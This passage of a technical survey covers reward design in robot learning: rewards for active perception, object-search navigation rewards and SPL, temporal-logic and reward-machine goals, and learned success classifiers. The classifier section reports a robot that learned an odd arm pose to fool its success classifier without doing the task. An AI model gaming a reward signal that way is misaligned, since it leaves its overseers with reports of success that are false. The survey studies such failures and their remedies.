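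A robot measuring a single property may not need to choose its actions. In *Learning Object Properties Using Robot Proprioception via Differentiable Robot-Object Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm held an object while a constant current ran through one joint motor for 0.6 seconds. A program then adjusted the object's mass in a simulation until the simulated joint moved like the real one. For four objects of 10 to 50 grams, the errors were 2 to 6 grams. The method needed a sensible starting guess. When it started from about 4.8 kilograms for a 50-gram ball, its final estimate was 4.85 kilograms.

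### A prediction after every touch

Calculating an entropy reward requires a model that gives the probability of each observation under each possible answer. Such a model is hard to build for images from a camera or touch sensor, and updating a belief with it can be slow. Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*, recommend rewarding correct predictions instead. One neural network chooses what to observe, another predicts the answer, and the first receives a reward when the prediction is correct.

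They calculated how much this substitute can differ from negative entropy. With a reward of 1 for a correct prediction, 0 for a wrong one and n possible answers, the gap is at most ln(e + n − 1) − 1 nats, after shifting the reward by a constant. For two answers that is 0.31 nats, while entropy ranges only from 0 to 0.69. The substitute rewards greater certainty, but the bound guarantees only a loose match to negative entropy. In tests where an agent had to recognise an image from partial views, rewards throughout the episode worked better than a single reward at the end.

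Schneider, Duret and colleagues (2025), in *Tactile MNIST*, use the same principle in a set of test tasks for touch. In the task that gives the work its name, a simulated sensor explores a raised model of a handwritten digit, up to 10 centimetres across. The sensor, a GelSight Mini, records how a small gel pad deforms against a surface. The agent gets 16 touches and no view of the digit, and must predict which digit it is after every touch. Each step earns

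base reward − loss(true answer, prediction)

The base reward covers movement, for example by penalizing abrupt actions. For digits, the loss can be the negative natural logarithm of the probability the agent assigned to the correct digit. The loss is 2.30 for a blind guess among ten digits, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01.

If the agent's probabilities are accurate, its average loss equals its entropy, so on average this reward matches a reward for certainty. If the agent is confident and wrong, it receives a large penalty. Because the loss applies at every step, the agent also benefits from getting information early, even without a discount factor. A learning algorithm can improve the predictions directly by comparing them with the true answers, and needs trial and error only for the movements.

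Schneider and colleagues' software, Active Perception Gym, contains 11 simple tasks without touch, and Tactile MNIST adds eight with it. They compared several learning methods with an agent that moved at random. Two versions of a method called APPLE, which can reuse old experience, generally did better than two methods that can't, APPLE-PPO and HAM. The results on touch were mixed:

| Touch task | Result |
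|---|---|
| Recognise a digit | APPLE-SAC reached 78% final accuracy |
| Count one to three stars among other shapes | no method clearly beat random movement |
| Tell geometric shapes apart | no method clearly beat random movement |
| Find the position and angle of a wrench | the best method, APPLE-CrossQ, was off by 3.4 cm and 63° |

The other four tasks require estimating an object's volume or centre of mass. Schneider and colleagues describe only simple tasks without touch as solved or nearly solved, and every method needed millions of interactions to learn a workable strategy.

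APPLE-SAC's accuracy fell from 78% to 66% when it was tested on real touch data from 3D-printed digits. That is a fairly small loss for a policy trained in simulation, but the data came from recorded touches, and the benchmark has no test in which a robot explores a real object live. The simulator also shifts objects at random to imitate accidental knocks and leaves out the forces between sensor and object, so an agent can use it to learn about shape but not about weight or friction.

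### How accurate does an estimate have to be?

In *Poke and Strike*, Aoyama, Moura and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to hit a puck into a target area beyond its arm's reach. The robot has one attempt because it can't retrieve the puck, but it may poke the puck first, as long as the puck stays within reach.

The strike depends on properties the robot can't see. A puck that leaves the pusher at speed v slides a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the dynamic friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the robot aims for 1.5 metres assuming a friction of 0.12, and the true value is 0.15, the puck stops after 1.2 metres and misses the target, which is a 20-centimetre square. Static friction, which resists the start of a slide, matters much less.

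Aoyama and colleagues turned such differences into a reward in three steps, all in simulation:

1. They trained a task policy to strike the puck, giving it the true friction, mass, bounciness and centre of mass. With this privileged information, it succeeded 98.7% of the time.
2. They gave the finished policy a wrong value for one property at a time and recorded how its success rate fell as the error grew. They fitted a single-peaked curve to the results and read off the largest error that kept success above a chosen share of the maximum.
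3. They trained a second policy to poke the puck while a neural network estimated its properties. This exploration policy earned a positive reward when every estimate was within its own error limit, and a negative one for leaving the workspace.

If the fitted curve is a bell curve of width s and the chosen share is 90% (an invented figure), the limit is about 0.46 × s. A property whose curve is half as wide must be estimated twice as accurately. In the striking task, the curves were steep for dynamic friction and the sideways position of the centre of mass. By the end of training, the robot estimated these two properties well, but its errors on less relevant properties stayed large.

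The reward therefore addresses both weaknesses of entropy. The robot gets almost no extra reward for learning facts that the task doesn't need, and it gets none for a confident mistake because the program compares each estimate with the true value.

### When to stop poking

Outside the simulator, the robot can't measure its errors, so it has to decide when to strike based on how uncertain its estimates are. Aoyama and colleagues trained five copies of the estimating network, each of which also predicted how far off its estimate might be. The robot's uncertainty combined these predictions with how much the five estimates differed. If one network estimated the friction at 0.10 and another at 0.14, the difference would add to the uncertainty even if each predicted only a small error.

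They then ran both policies in simulation and recorded how uncertain the robot was about each property before successful strikes. They set each property's limit at a chosen percentile of those values. The robot stops poking and strikes once its uncertainty about every property is below that property's limit. Reaching that point took less than 1.2 seconds on average.

The complete system succeeded in 90.1% of simulated trials, and none of seven alternatives exceeded 40%. Some of these were single policies with a memory of recent events, rewarded for the strike. They learned to push the puck first, but the reward came so long after the pushes that it was hard to connect the two. Others learned by imitating a task policy that was given the friction. That policy had no need to test the puck by pushing it before the strike, so the policies that imitated it didn't learn to do so either.

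A separate comparison kept the method the same and changed only the error limits in the exploration reward:

| Error limits in the reward | Exploration succeeded | Strike succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Loosest limit for every property | 91.7% | 47.3% |
| Tightest limit for every property | 8.0% | 2.9% |
| A limit for each property, from the task | 92.3% | 90.1% |

With loose limits, the robot met its goal nearly every time, but the goal was too easy to be much use for striking. With tight limits, it almost never earned the reward, so it had little to learn from.

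This comparison shows that the limits matter, but it tests only two extremes, and a single limit between them might have done better than either. Aoyama and colleagues did not test an entropy reward. They also did not test the two earlier exploration methods they consider closest to theirs, which need further simulation for each new object before the robot can act. The experiment therefore can't show how much better a task-based reward is than a good general reward for information.

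### On the KUKA arm

Aoyama and colleagues transferred the policies to a KUKA iiwa arm and tracked the puck with a motion-capture system. They used pucks with three different undersides. The robot estimated a dynamic friction of 0.09 for ball bearings, 0.12 for nylon and 0.15 for aluminium, and hit the target in 8 of 9 attempts.

It also succeeded in all three attempts with a puck whose centre of mass was in the middle. Exploration failed when the weight was moved to the left or right. Real pucks with off-centre weights veered off course much more than simulated ones, probably because the simulator treated the contact between puck and table as a single point. The estimates were wrong, but the uncertainty stayed above its limit, which gave the robot a usable warning that they were unreliable.

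In a second task, the robot had to push a carton of eggs to the edge of a table without knocking it off. It succeeded in 5 of 5 attempts with the eggs on the left and 3 of 5 with the eggs on the right. Its estimates of the centre of mass converged to the correct values in both cases, so the two failures may have come from the pushing rather than the probing.

The method measures each property's effect separately, so it can miss the combined effect of several errors, a limitation Aoyama and colleagues acknowledge. Errors in friction and the centre of mass may each be harmless alone but spoil the shot together. Even if the effects are independent, six errors that each cut success to 90% of the maximum would together cut it to 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the maximum.

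## 2017 to 2026: rewarding a robot for finding a named object

Aoyama and colleagues' robot started with its puck in front of it, but a robot that has to find a bed in an unfamiliar house must first get to a place where it can see one. The simplest reward for this is given only when the robot arrives. Ye and Yang (2021), in *Efficient Robotic Object Search Via HIEM*, give the example of a 2017 system by Zhu and colleagues, in which the robot had to reach the place shown in a photograph. It received a high reward there and zero or a small penalty everywhere else. A robot that starts out moving at random rarely reaches its target, so researchers have added rewards for getting closer, for exploring, or for reaching other objects on the way.

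### The task and its score

Object-goal navigation is the task of finding any object of a named category in an unfamiliar building. *PIRLNav* (Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues, 2023) uses a common version. A simulated robot starts somewhere in a 3D scan of a building and receives the name of a category, such as "bed". It has a colour camera and a sensor for its position and heading relative to where it started, but no map. At each step it can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees left or right, tilt the camera up or down, or stop.

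Stopping is the report action, which declares the object found. The robot succeeds if it stops within 500 steps, less than 1 metre from an object of the right category, at a spot from which it could see the object by turning. A robot that walks past the bed without recognising it therefore gets no credit.

*Learning Object-conditioned Exploration using Distributed Soft Actor Critic* (Wahid, Stone and colleagues, 2020) describes no stop action. The robot succeeds when it is within 1 metre of the object and has it in the central 20% of the camera image, so it could in principle succeed without detecting that it has found the object.

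The success rate ignores how long the robot wandered. The usual second measure is SPL, or success weighted by path length. Each episode scores

S × (shortest route) / (the longer of the route taken and the shortest route)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and SPL is the average over all episodes. A robot that travels 8 metres to an object with a shortest route of 5 metres scores 0.625. SPL needs to be read together with the success rate, because a robot that takes perfect routes but fails half the time scores 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds by routes twice as long as necessary.

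A perfect SPL is unrealistic because the shortest route leads straight to the object, and the robot doesn't know where the object is. When Wahid and colleagues had 12 people steer the simulated robot through unfamiliar homes, the people succeeded 86% of the time with an SPL of 0.80.

### One reward, term by term

Wahid and colleagues, who worked at Google, trained a two-wheeled robot in scans of 25 real homes and tested it in five others. It searched for nine kinds of object, starting up to 15 metres away. Its reward at each step was the sum of four terms:

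| Term | Reward | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1.0 | whether the robot has reached the object |
| Progress | 0.1 per metre gained | the length of the shortest route to the object |
| Step | −0.01 | time |
| Collision | −0.05 | whether the robot has hit something |

Only the success term is a goal-level reward. The progress term is reward shaping, and the other two terms don't depend on whether the house contains the named object.

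The progress term can exceed the success reward. Ignoring discounting, a robot that starts 12 metres away earns 1.2 for the approach and 1.0 for the success. A collision reduces the reward by as much as moving half a metre farther away.

To calculate progress, the training program needs a complete map and the object's true position. This is privileged information, so continuing to train with this reward in a real home would require first mapping the home and locating the object.

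The trained robot succeeded 68% of the time, with an SPL of 0.58, when it had a camera, a laser range sensor and a mask marking the target's pixels in the image. Because the mask showed where the target was in the image, the robot had much less recognition to do itself. In a comparison that also used a depth camera, removing the mask lowered the average SPL from 0.52 to 0.28.

Wahid and colleagues deliberately did not reward the robot for exploring well. It still learned to circle in open areas to look around, to peek into a room only as far as necessary, and to head for the kitchen when looking for an oven. Like the glance in the mug example, looking around raised the return but was not itself rewarded. The robot also revisited places it had already searched, which Wahid and colleagues attribute to its limited memory.

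### The cost of looking in an empty room

Maksymets and colleagues (2021) argue in *THDA* that the usual reward penalizes exploration, and Ramrakhya and colleagues repeat the criticism. The progress term takes away reward for every metre the robot moves away from the object, even when the robot is sensibly checking a room that turns out to be empty.

Suppose the bed is 6 metres away to the left, and the robot first checks a room 4 metres away to the right. It moves 25 centimetres per step, turns take no time, and the discount factor is 0.99, the value Wahid and colleagues used. Their reward then gives these returns:

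| Term | Straight to the bed | Empty room first |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Progress | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Step | −0.21 | −0.43 |
| Total | 1.12 | 0.48 |

The mistake lowers the robot's total reward by 0.64, and each of the three terms accounts for about a third of that. Without discounting, the progress term would not have lowered the total, because the robot regains the lost reward on its way back out.

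The shaping theorem of Ng and colleagues can remove the progress term's third. If the program multiplies the new distance by γ, so that each step earns 0.1 × (d_before − 0.99 × d_now), both routes receive a total of 0.6 from this term. This holds even though the robot doesn't know where the bed is, because every way of searching gets the same amount added. (When time runs out, the leftover term is tiny, since 0.99⁵⁰⁰ is less than 0.01.)

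The other 0.43 remains. It is the price of arriving later, and any reward that favours quick success will charge it.

The theorem also doesn't solve a problem that Maksymets and colleagues stress: training uses a limited number of homes. The best policy for 25 familiar homes is to remember where the beds are and go straight to them, so a robot may earn a high return without learning to search. This would be true even if the robot were rewarded only for success, as long as earlier success earned more.

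Maksymets and colleagues proposed rewarding the robot for exploring until it sees the object, and then for reaching it quickly. They also inserted scanned household objects at arbitrary places in the training homes, which makes memorising less useful. They report that all their changes together raised success on a standard benchmark from 14% to 27%, and SPL from 7.5% to 11.1%, but these figures don't separate the effect of the new reward from that of the other changes.

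If the robot can choose to stop, the step penalty can also encourage it to give up. With a success reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.01 per step, the penalties for 100 more steps cancel the reward for success, ignoring discounting, so a robot that expects a longer search does better to stop. Maksymets and colleagues used a success reward of 10 with the same penalty, so the penalties for even a full 500-step search add up to only half the success reward. Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021), in *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectNav*, report that a sparse reward can also reduce exploration and cause quitting.

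### Distance rewards that lead into dead ends

If the training program has no map, it may have to measure the robot's distance to the goal in a straight line. The robot can then get stuck close to the goal but on the wrong side of a wall, because every way out first takes it farther away.

*Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated the problem in a simulated maze. The agent knew its own coordinates and the goal's. It earned 1 if it reached the goal, and otherwise lost an amount equal to its distance from the goal at the end of the episode. Reaching the goal was still the best outcome under this reward, but the agent never did so in any of five training runs. It always learned to go into a corridor at the top of the maze and stay there.

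Their remedy, Sibling Rivalry, makes two attempts from the same start towards the same goal. An attempt that fails earns

the smaller of 0 and (distance from the other attempt's endpoint − distance from the goal)

If both attempts end at the same spot in a dead end, 2 metres from the goal, each earns −2. If one of them instead ends 4 metres from the goal and 5 metres from that spot, it earns 0, so the agent gains by leaving the dead end. The program also usually ignores whichever of two failed attempts ended closer to the goal when it updates the policy, so that the policy doesn't settle where that attempt ended. With this method, the agent solved the maze in all five runs.

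The shortest-route distance that Wahid and colleagues used avoids this problem, because every step along the shortest route reduces that distance, but calculating it requires the map.

### What changing the reward changed

Madhavan, Pal and Christensen (2022), in *Role of reward shaping in object-goal navigation*, tried to reward a robot for getting closer to its target, using distances estimated from what the robot could see instead of a map. They started with a binary reward, which gave the robot a large reward at the target and a small penalty for every other step. An earlier system by Pal and colleagues had added a partial reward for identifying "parent" objects, large things that tend to be near the target. The robot had to be within 1 metre of the parent, and the partial reward was the target reward multiplied by 0.1 and by a measure of how closely the two objects are related.

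Madhavan and colleagues extended the partial reward to the target itself, dropped the limit of 1 metre, and made the constant depend on distance. In one version it was

0.1 × (1 − 0.15 × distance in metres)

so an object 1 metre away counted for more than twice as much as one 4 metres away. The other version used no depth measurements and relied on how much an object's outline had grown in the image since the robot first saw it.

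They trained four existing navigation models with each reward in AI2-THOR, a simulator of indoor rooms, for 3 million episodes per model. The results below are averages of five runs, in percent:

| Model | Success, binary | Success, depth | Success, outline | SPL, binary | SPL, depth | SPL, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 33.1 | 31.7 | 35.3 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| SAVN | 34.7 | 32.2 | 39.6 | 11.0 | 6.6 | 10.5 |
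| MJOLNIR-O | 58.8 | 66.4 | 66.3 | 18.5 | 11.6 | 15.8 |
| MJOLNIR-R | 65.5 | 77.1 | 69.7 | 24.4 | 15.0 | 16.8 |

The results varied by about 1 percentage point or less between runs, so the larger gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. With the depth reward, MJOLNIR-R found the object more often but took far longer routes. SPL divided by the success rate, a rough measure of efficiency in successful searches, fell from 0.37 to 0.19.

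Madhavan and colleagues suggest that the robot now had a reason to explore around parent objects before going to the target. They don't consider this a major drawback, but it would be one for a robot that has to fetch something quickly. The depth formula also rewards the robot for being near an object rather than for getting nearer, so it can gain by lingering. The older partial reward, with its limit of 1 metre, did at least as well as the binary reward on both measures for all four models, so a more detailed signal was not always better.

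Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?*, compared two rewards in a system that builds a map as it goes and whose policy only chooses which corner of the map to head for next. Both rewards included a term for newly explored area. One added a reward for getting closer to the target, and the other added a success bonus and a penalty for each step.

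The reward with the distance term did better in SPL, 45.8% to 43.3%. Wang and colleagues write that its success rate was 0.8 percentage points higher, but their results table shows a difference of 1.4 points, 85.2% to 83.8%. Either difference is too small to show much, because two independent sets of 1,000 test episodes with a true success rate of 84% would typically differ by about 1.6 points by chance. They also report only one result for each reward, so readers can't tell how much a second training run would have changed it.

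The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the distance term, because the better reward lacked the success bonus and the step penalty too. Still, a policy trained without an explicit reward for finding the object did at least as well as one trained with it.

Other parts of the same system mattered more. Wang and colleagues raised SPL from 43.3% to 47.5% by keeping the weaker reward and adding a hand-written rule that made the robot stick to a chosen destination. In a version with no trained policy, an object detector tuned to these homes raised SPL from 40.9% to 47.6%.

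### Rewards for getting to something else first

A designer can reward the robot for reaching things that are easier to find than the target, instead of measuring distance. Ye and Yang did this in House3D, a simulator of furnished houses. A high-level policy picks an object in view, and a low-level policy earns a reward of 1 for approaching it. The high-level policy earns 1 only when the robot reaches the target. If a sofa hides the television, for example, the robot can learn to approach the sofa first. The robot will often reach a visible object by chance, so it gets rewards to learn from long before it finds the target.

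A low-level policy rewarded for reaching a subgoal, such as a sofa, will go all the way there even if the target, a television, comes into view after two steps. Ye and Yang therefore trained a second low-level policy on the same experience but rewarded it only for the target. The first policy chose all of the robot's actions at the start of training, and its share gradually fell to zero. The robot also learned when to abandon a subgoal early.

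Ye and Yang report that all the methods without subgoal rewards had unsatisfactory success rates. Methods that trained the low-level policy on subgoal rewards alone found the target more often, but took longer routes than the full system. This resembles how Riedmiller and colleagues used auxiliary rewards, which changed what a robot experienced without counting towards its score for the task.

Ye and Yang trained and tested each robot in the same house, so it could learn where things were. Their results are therefore evidence about learning from rare rewards. They acknowledge that they were not trying to train a robot to search new homes.

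Hindsight relabelling lets a robot learn more from failed attempts. Suppose a robot tries to move its gripper to point A but moves it to point B instead. The program stores the attempt as a failure to reach A, then stores it again with B as the goal. The second copy is a success, so a policy that takes the goal as an input can learn from it how to reach B.

Eppe, Nguyen and Wermter (2019), in *From semantics to execution*, combined this method with a planner, a program that works out a sequence of subgoals from hand-written rules about what each action requires and achieves. To pull a block into reach with a rake, for example, a simulated arm first has to grasp the rake. The learner received −1 at every step until it reached the current subgoal and 0 when it did. The same rule applied to every subgoal, so nobody had to design separate rewards for grasping, placing or dragging.

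The arm learned the rake task and how to stack two blocks, but it couldn't reliably add a third. In another test, a simulated four-legged walker had to reach a point in one of four connected rooms. It eventually succeeded every time. A system that learned its own subgoals improved faster at first but never succeeded more than 70% of the time.

Eppe and colleagues always gave their robots the positions of all the objects and the goal, with some noise added. A robot searching for a bed has no coordinates to aim for. If it ended up next to a chair, a program could store the episode as a successful search for a chair, but that would teach the robot little about where people put beds. Relabelling also needs some attempts to get near the real goal. In Trott and colleagues' maze, a learner with hindsight relabelling reached the goal in only one of five runs.

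### Copying people, then rewarding success

Ramrakhya and colleagues trained a simulated robot with the sparse reward, but first had it imitate people. Workers recruited online steered the robot, producing 77,000 demonstrations in about 2,378 hours. A neural network learned from these demonstrations to predict what a person would do next at each step. This method, called behaviour cloning, uses no reward. It gave the robot a success rate of 64.1% in homes it had not trained in.

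Further training with a reward only for success raised the success rate to 70.4%, and SPL from 27.1% to 34.1%. On the separate test homes of a public competition, the success rate was 65.0%. When the robot started from scratch, it learned essentially nothing from the same reward.

Switching abruptly from imitation to reward learning can quickly ruin a good policy. The reward-learning algorithm relies on a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each situation, and an untrained critic misjudges the robot's actions. Imitation doesn't train a critic, and one trained on the demonstrations would predict success for every search. Ramrakhya and colleagues therefore kept the policy fixed for the first 8 million steps while the critic learned from the robot's successes and failures, then gradually let the policy change as well. In a smaller test with 20,000 demonstrations, imitation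 alone reached 52.0%, an abrupt switch to reward learning 53.6%, and the gradual switch 61.9%.

They also tried demonstrations that cost nothing to collect. One set followed the shortest route to the object. Another came from a program that explored the house systematically until it detected the object, then went to it.

| Demonstrations | Success after imitation | Success after reward training from an equal start |
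|---|---|---|
| 240,000 shortest routes | 6.4% | 43.6% |
| 70,000 systematic explorations | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| 77,000 human searches | 64.1% | 66.1% |

For the last column, Ramrakhya and colleagues picked versions of the three policies that all succeeded about 48% of the time in a set of training homes, then trained them with the same reward. The large differences that remained came from what each policy had learned to imitate. A reward for finding the object doesn't specify how to search, and a robot with limited training may keep much of its original way of searching.

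The shortest routes were poor examples because the program that produced them had a map. It never had to look around, so the robot couldn't learn to look around by imitating it. The policies that imitated a puck-striking robot with known friction had failed to learn poking for the same reason.

Ramrakhya and colleagues then examined 592 failed searches by hand. In 21% of them, the object was on another floor and the robot didn't manage the stairs. In 20%, the robot saw the object but didn't go to it. In only about 6%, the robot failed because it went in circles or explored badly. In 27%, the robot had found an object of the right kind that the dataset hadn't labeled. If the same share applies to all the robot's failures, its true success rate was about 78%, not 70.4%.

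### Searching without a learned reward

Some researchers doubt that a robot should learn to find objects entirely from a reward. Chaplot, Gandhi and colleagues (2020), in *Object Goal Navigation using Goal-Oriented Semantic Exploration*, point out that a policy trained to map images to actions has to learn obstacle avoidance, memory, planning and where objects are usually found, all from one goal-driven reward. Ramakrishnan, Chaplot and colleagues (2022), in *PONI*, add that such training takes a lot of computation and that the resulting policies tend to work poorly in new homes.

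The alternative is to divide the work. An object detector labels what the camera sees, a program adds the labels to a map, and a standard route planner drives the robot. That leaves only the choice of where to look next. Chaplot and colleagues still trained a policy with rewards to make that choice, whereas the system in *PONI* learns to make it without acting in the simulator. L3MVN uses a large language model to estimate which unexplored area is likely to contain the object. The model's training has already taught it that televisions are usually in living rooms, so the robot doesn't have to learn this through thousands of rewarded searches.

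Even a crude rule can do well. Wang and colleagues tested a version of their system that headed for randomly chosen corners of its map. These are results from the same collection of scanned homes, called Gibson:

| How the system chooses where to look | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| Random corners of the map | 83.8% | 47.6% |
| Random edges of the explored area | 79.9% | 45.8% |
| L3MVN | 76.8% | 38.8% |
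| *PONI* | 73.6% | 41.0% |
| Wang and colleagues' trained policy | 84.4% | 48.2% |
| People | 98.0% | 53.3% |

The trained policy beat the random corners by 0.6 points on both measures, which is well within chance variation. The rows for L3MVN and PONI are weaker evidence about how to choose a destination, because those systems also differ in other parts, such as the object detector.

This is good evidence that a learned reward adds little in these homes once a robot has a good map and detector, but it may not hold elsewhere. In *Learning Exploration Policies for Navigation*, Chen, Gupta and Gupta (2019) argue that hand-written exploration fails when the robot misjudges its position, can't deal with obstacles such as closed doors, ignores where objects usually are, and depends on specialised sensors. The two scripted searchers that Wahid and colleagues tested ignored the type of object they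 were looking for, and reached SPLs of 0.30 and 0.32, compared with 0.58 for the trained robot.

The ranking also depends on which homes are used for testing. On validation scenes from the HM3D collection of homes, Wang and colleagues' map-based system succeeded 55.4% of the time without retraining. Ramrakhya and colleagues' robot, which had trained on human demonstrations in that collection, succeeded 70.4% of the time.

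The divided design has worked better on physical robots. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2023) compared the approaches in six real homes. A map-building system with a learned exploration policy succeeded 90% of the time. A policy trained from images to actions succeeded 77% of the time in simulation but only 23% in the homes, because real camera images differed too much from simulated ones. This is a strong argument for keeping raw images away from the policy, but it doesn't settle which reward the policy should have, or whether it needs one.

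Wang and colleagues tested five robotics researchers, who saw only what the robot saw. The researchers found the object almost every time, but their successful routes were no more direct than the robot's. SPL divided by success rate is 0.54 for the people and 0.57 for the trained policy, though the robot's average leaves out the searches it failed, which were probably harder. Wang and colleagues also inspected 1,000 of their system's searches and counted 120 failures. In 68 of these the detector made a mistake, most often mistaking a bed for a sofa, and in 15 the robot ran out of time before it had explored enough.

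## 2016 to 2026: deciding automatically whether the goal was reached

Most of the searching robots were trained in simulators, but outside a simulator a success detector has to work from sensor readings. Researchers have tried formal statements of the goal that a program checks against measurements, classifiers trained on images of success, and general models that compare a video of the attempt with a written instruction. The detector's output becomes the reward.

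### Turning a sentence into a number

In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) wrote goals as formulas in a language they call truncated linear temporal logic. Its basic statements, such as "the gripper is less than 3 centimetres from the slot", compare a measurement with a limit. Operators such as "and", "not", "always", "eventually" and "until" combine these statements into a description of a whole episode.

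A program then uses the formula to compute a number for the episode, called the robustness, which is positive if the episode satisfied the formula and negative if it violated it. The value of each basic statement is the margin by which it holds. "Always" takes the lowest margin in the episode, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of the two values it joins.

Suppose the goal is "eventually be less than 3 centimetres from the toaster's slot, and always stay more than 1 centimetre from its side" (invented figures, in centimetres):

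| Moment | Distance to slot | Margin (3 − distance) | Distance to side | Margin (distance − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −17 | 12 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 | −7 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

"Eventually" gives 2 and "always" gives 0.5, so the reward for the episode is 0.5. If the gripper had stopped at the third moment, the reward would have been −1, and if it had stopped at the second, −7. A near miss therefore gets a higher reward than a wide one, which doesn't happen with a sparse reward. The robot also can't make up for touching the toaster by getting closer to the slot, as it could if the designer had added the two margins together.

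Li and colleagues compared this reward with two hand-made ones on a simulated three-joint arm. In the easier task, the arm had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. One hand-made reward was 5 near the goal, −2 inside an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. The other fell with distance from the goal and rose with distance from the obstacles, with weights the researchers had tuned. The tuned reward did about as well as the formula.

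The harder task was to visit three goals in a fixed order while avoiding three obstacles. The formula did considerably better than the tuned reward on this task. The reward with fixed values produced no useful policy because the robot earned it so rarely.

The researchers scored every policy by its robustness, although only one of the rewards had trained the robot to increase that number. This was reasonable because a positive value guarantees that the robot did the task. But a policy with a lower average robustness might succeed just as often.

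### Toast without tracking the toast

A test on a physical Baxter robot did count successes. Baxter had to put a piece of bread in a toaster. The formula required the robot never to hit the table or the toaster, to reach the slot eventually, to keep its gripper closed until then, and to keep it open afterwards. Training took 80 rounds of 10 attempts, or about 80 minutes of movement.

The resulting policy succeeded in all 10 test trials. A policy trained with a hand-made reward failed because it never learned when to open the gripper. That reward was a weighted sum of terms for the distance to the slot, the distance to the toaster and the gripper's opening, and Li and colleagues set the weights by hand. They note that an exhaustive search for better weights isn't feasible on a physical robot, so a hand-made reward with other weights might have worked.

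Neither reward depended on where the toast was. A motion-tracking system measured the gripper's position, so an empty gripper making the same movements would have earned the full reward. Despite its purpose, this was closer to a motion-level reward. The same language could easily express "the toast is in the slot", but a program could check that only by tracking the toast.

Taking the lowest value also requires the margins to be on comparable scales. The gripper's opening ran from 0 to 100, so the researchers rescaled it by hand to match the distances. Without rescaling, a robot may work on only one part of the task.

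### Goals that depend on what happened before

A robot that has to deliver coffee and mail to an office should be rewarded for arriving only if it has collected both. Its position alone doesn't show whether it has. A reward machine, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps track of this with a small number of states, moving between them when certain conditions become true.

*Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Illanes, Yan and colleagues, uses this delivery as an example. A machine for it could have the states "nothing collected", "coffee", "mail", "both" and "delivered". Collecting the coffee first moves the machine from "nothing collected" to "coffee". The robot receives a reward of 1 when the machine moves from "both" to "delivered", and 0 at every other step.

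The learning program has access to the reward machine, which gives it more information about the task than the reward alone. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use the machine to split a task into parts, generate shaping rewards automatically, and work out what reward an experience would have earned in a different machine state. For example, the program can use a trip to the mail without coffee to learn how to get there with coffee.

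Temporal logic and reward machines both depend on a program that reports the basic facts correctly. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this assumption unrealistic because robot sensors are seldom perfect. If a sensor wrongly reports "coffee collected" on 1% of steps, independently each time, the chance of at least one false report in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The machine above cannot return to its earlier state after such a report. A formula with "eventually" has a similar weakness because it uses the most favourable reading in the whole episode.

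*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) gives the example of a miner who must bring gold to a depot but can't always tell gold from other ore. A miner who trusts a single reading may deliver the wrong mineral, so it may be better to dig in several places first. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) defines the reward over beliefs about the reward machine's state, much as other researchers have done with a robot's belief about an object.

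### Learning from pictures of success

Some goals are hard to define in terms of measurements. For example, a tablecloth should lie smoothly over a table, but few people could define "smoothly" that way. It is easier to photograph a well-laid tablecloth and train a classifier to distinguish those photographs from other images. The classifier's estimate of the probability of success then becomes the reward.

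In *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019), a robot had to push a green object onto a red marker. It learned to move its arm in a peculiar way that brought the classifier's output to 1.0, indicating success, while the object was still off the marker. The classifier's training images of failure had not included anything like this pose. To prevent this, a designer would have to supply images of every kind of failure the robot might reach, which is hard to do in advance.

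The remedy Singh describes, called VICE, uses images from the robot's own attempts as examples of failure. The program first trains the policy to raise its score from a fixed classifier. It then retrains the classifier to distinguish the user's images of success from the robot's latest images, and repeats the cycle. If the robot finds a pose that wrongly earns a high score, images of that pose are included among the failures in the next round.

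This labels the robot's real successes as failures too, but they still score higher than false ones. With equal numbers of images from the user and the robot, an ideal classifier scores each kind of image by the share that came from the user. If a tenth of the robot's images show success, a success scores 1 / (1 + 0.1), or 0.91. Even if all the robot's images show success, a success scores 0.5. A pose that appears only among the robot's images scores 0.

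VICE needed thousands of images of success. Singh and his colleagues reduced this by letting the program ask a person about selected images, chosen with the help of the classifier's estimates. The combined method started with about 80 images of success and asked the person to label another 25 to 75:

| Task | Questions to a person | Robot's practice time |
|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | slightly over 1 hour |
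| Put a book in an empty slot on a shelf | fewer than 75 | under 4 hours |
| Drape a cloth over a box | fewer than 75 | under 4 hours |

Singh describes these tasks as solved but gives no success rates. For comparison, Singh also tested a reward for bringing the gripper close to a target position in the cloth task. With this reward, the robot moved its gripper there in a straight line and failed to drape the cloth, which can't be done with a straight-line movement. In the bookshelf task, the classifier accepted a book in any empty slot, and the robot usually chose the nearest slot.

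### The hand in front of the object

A person can make the same kind of mistake as a classifier. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a person repeatedly watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. A program fits a reward function to these choices, and the robot trains on that function. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour.

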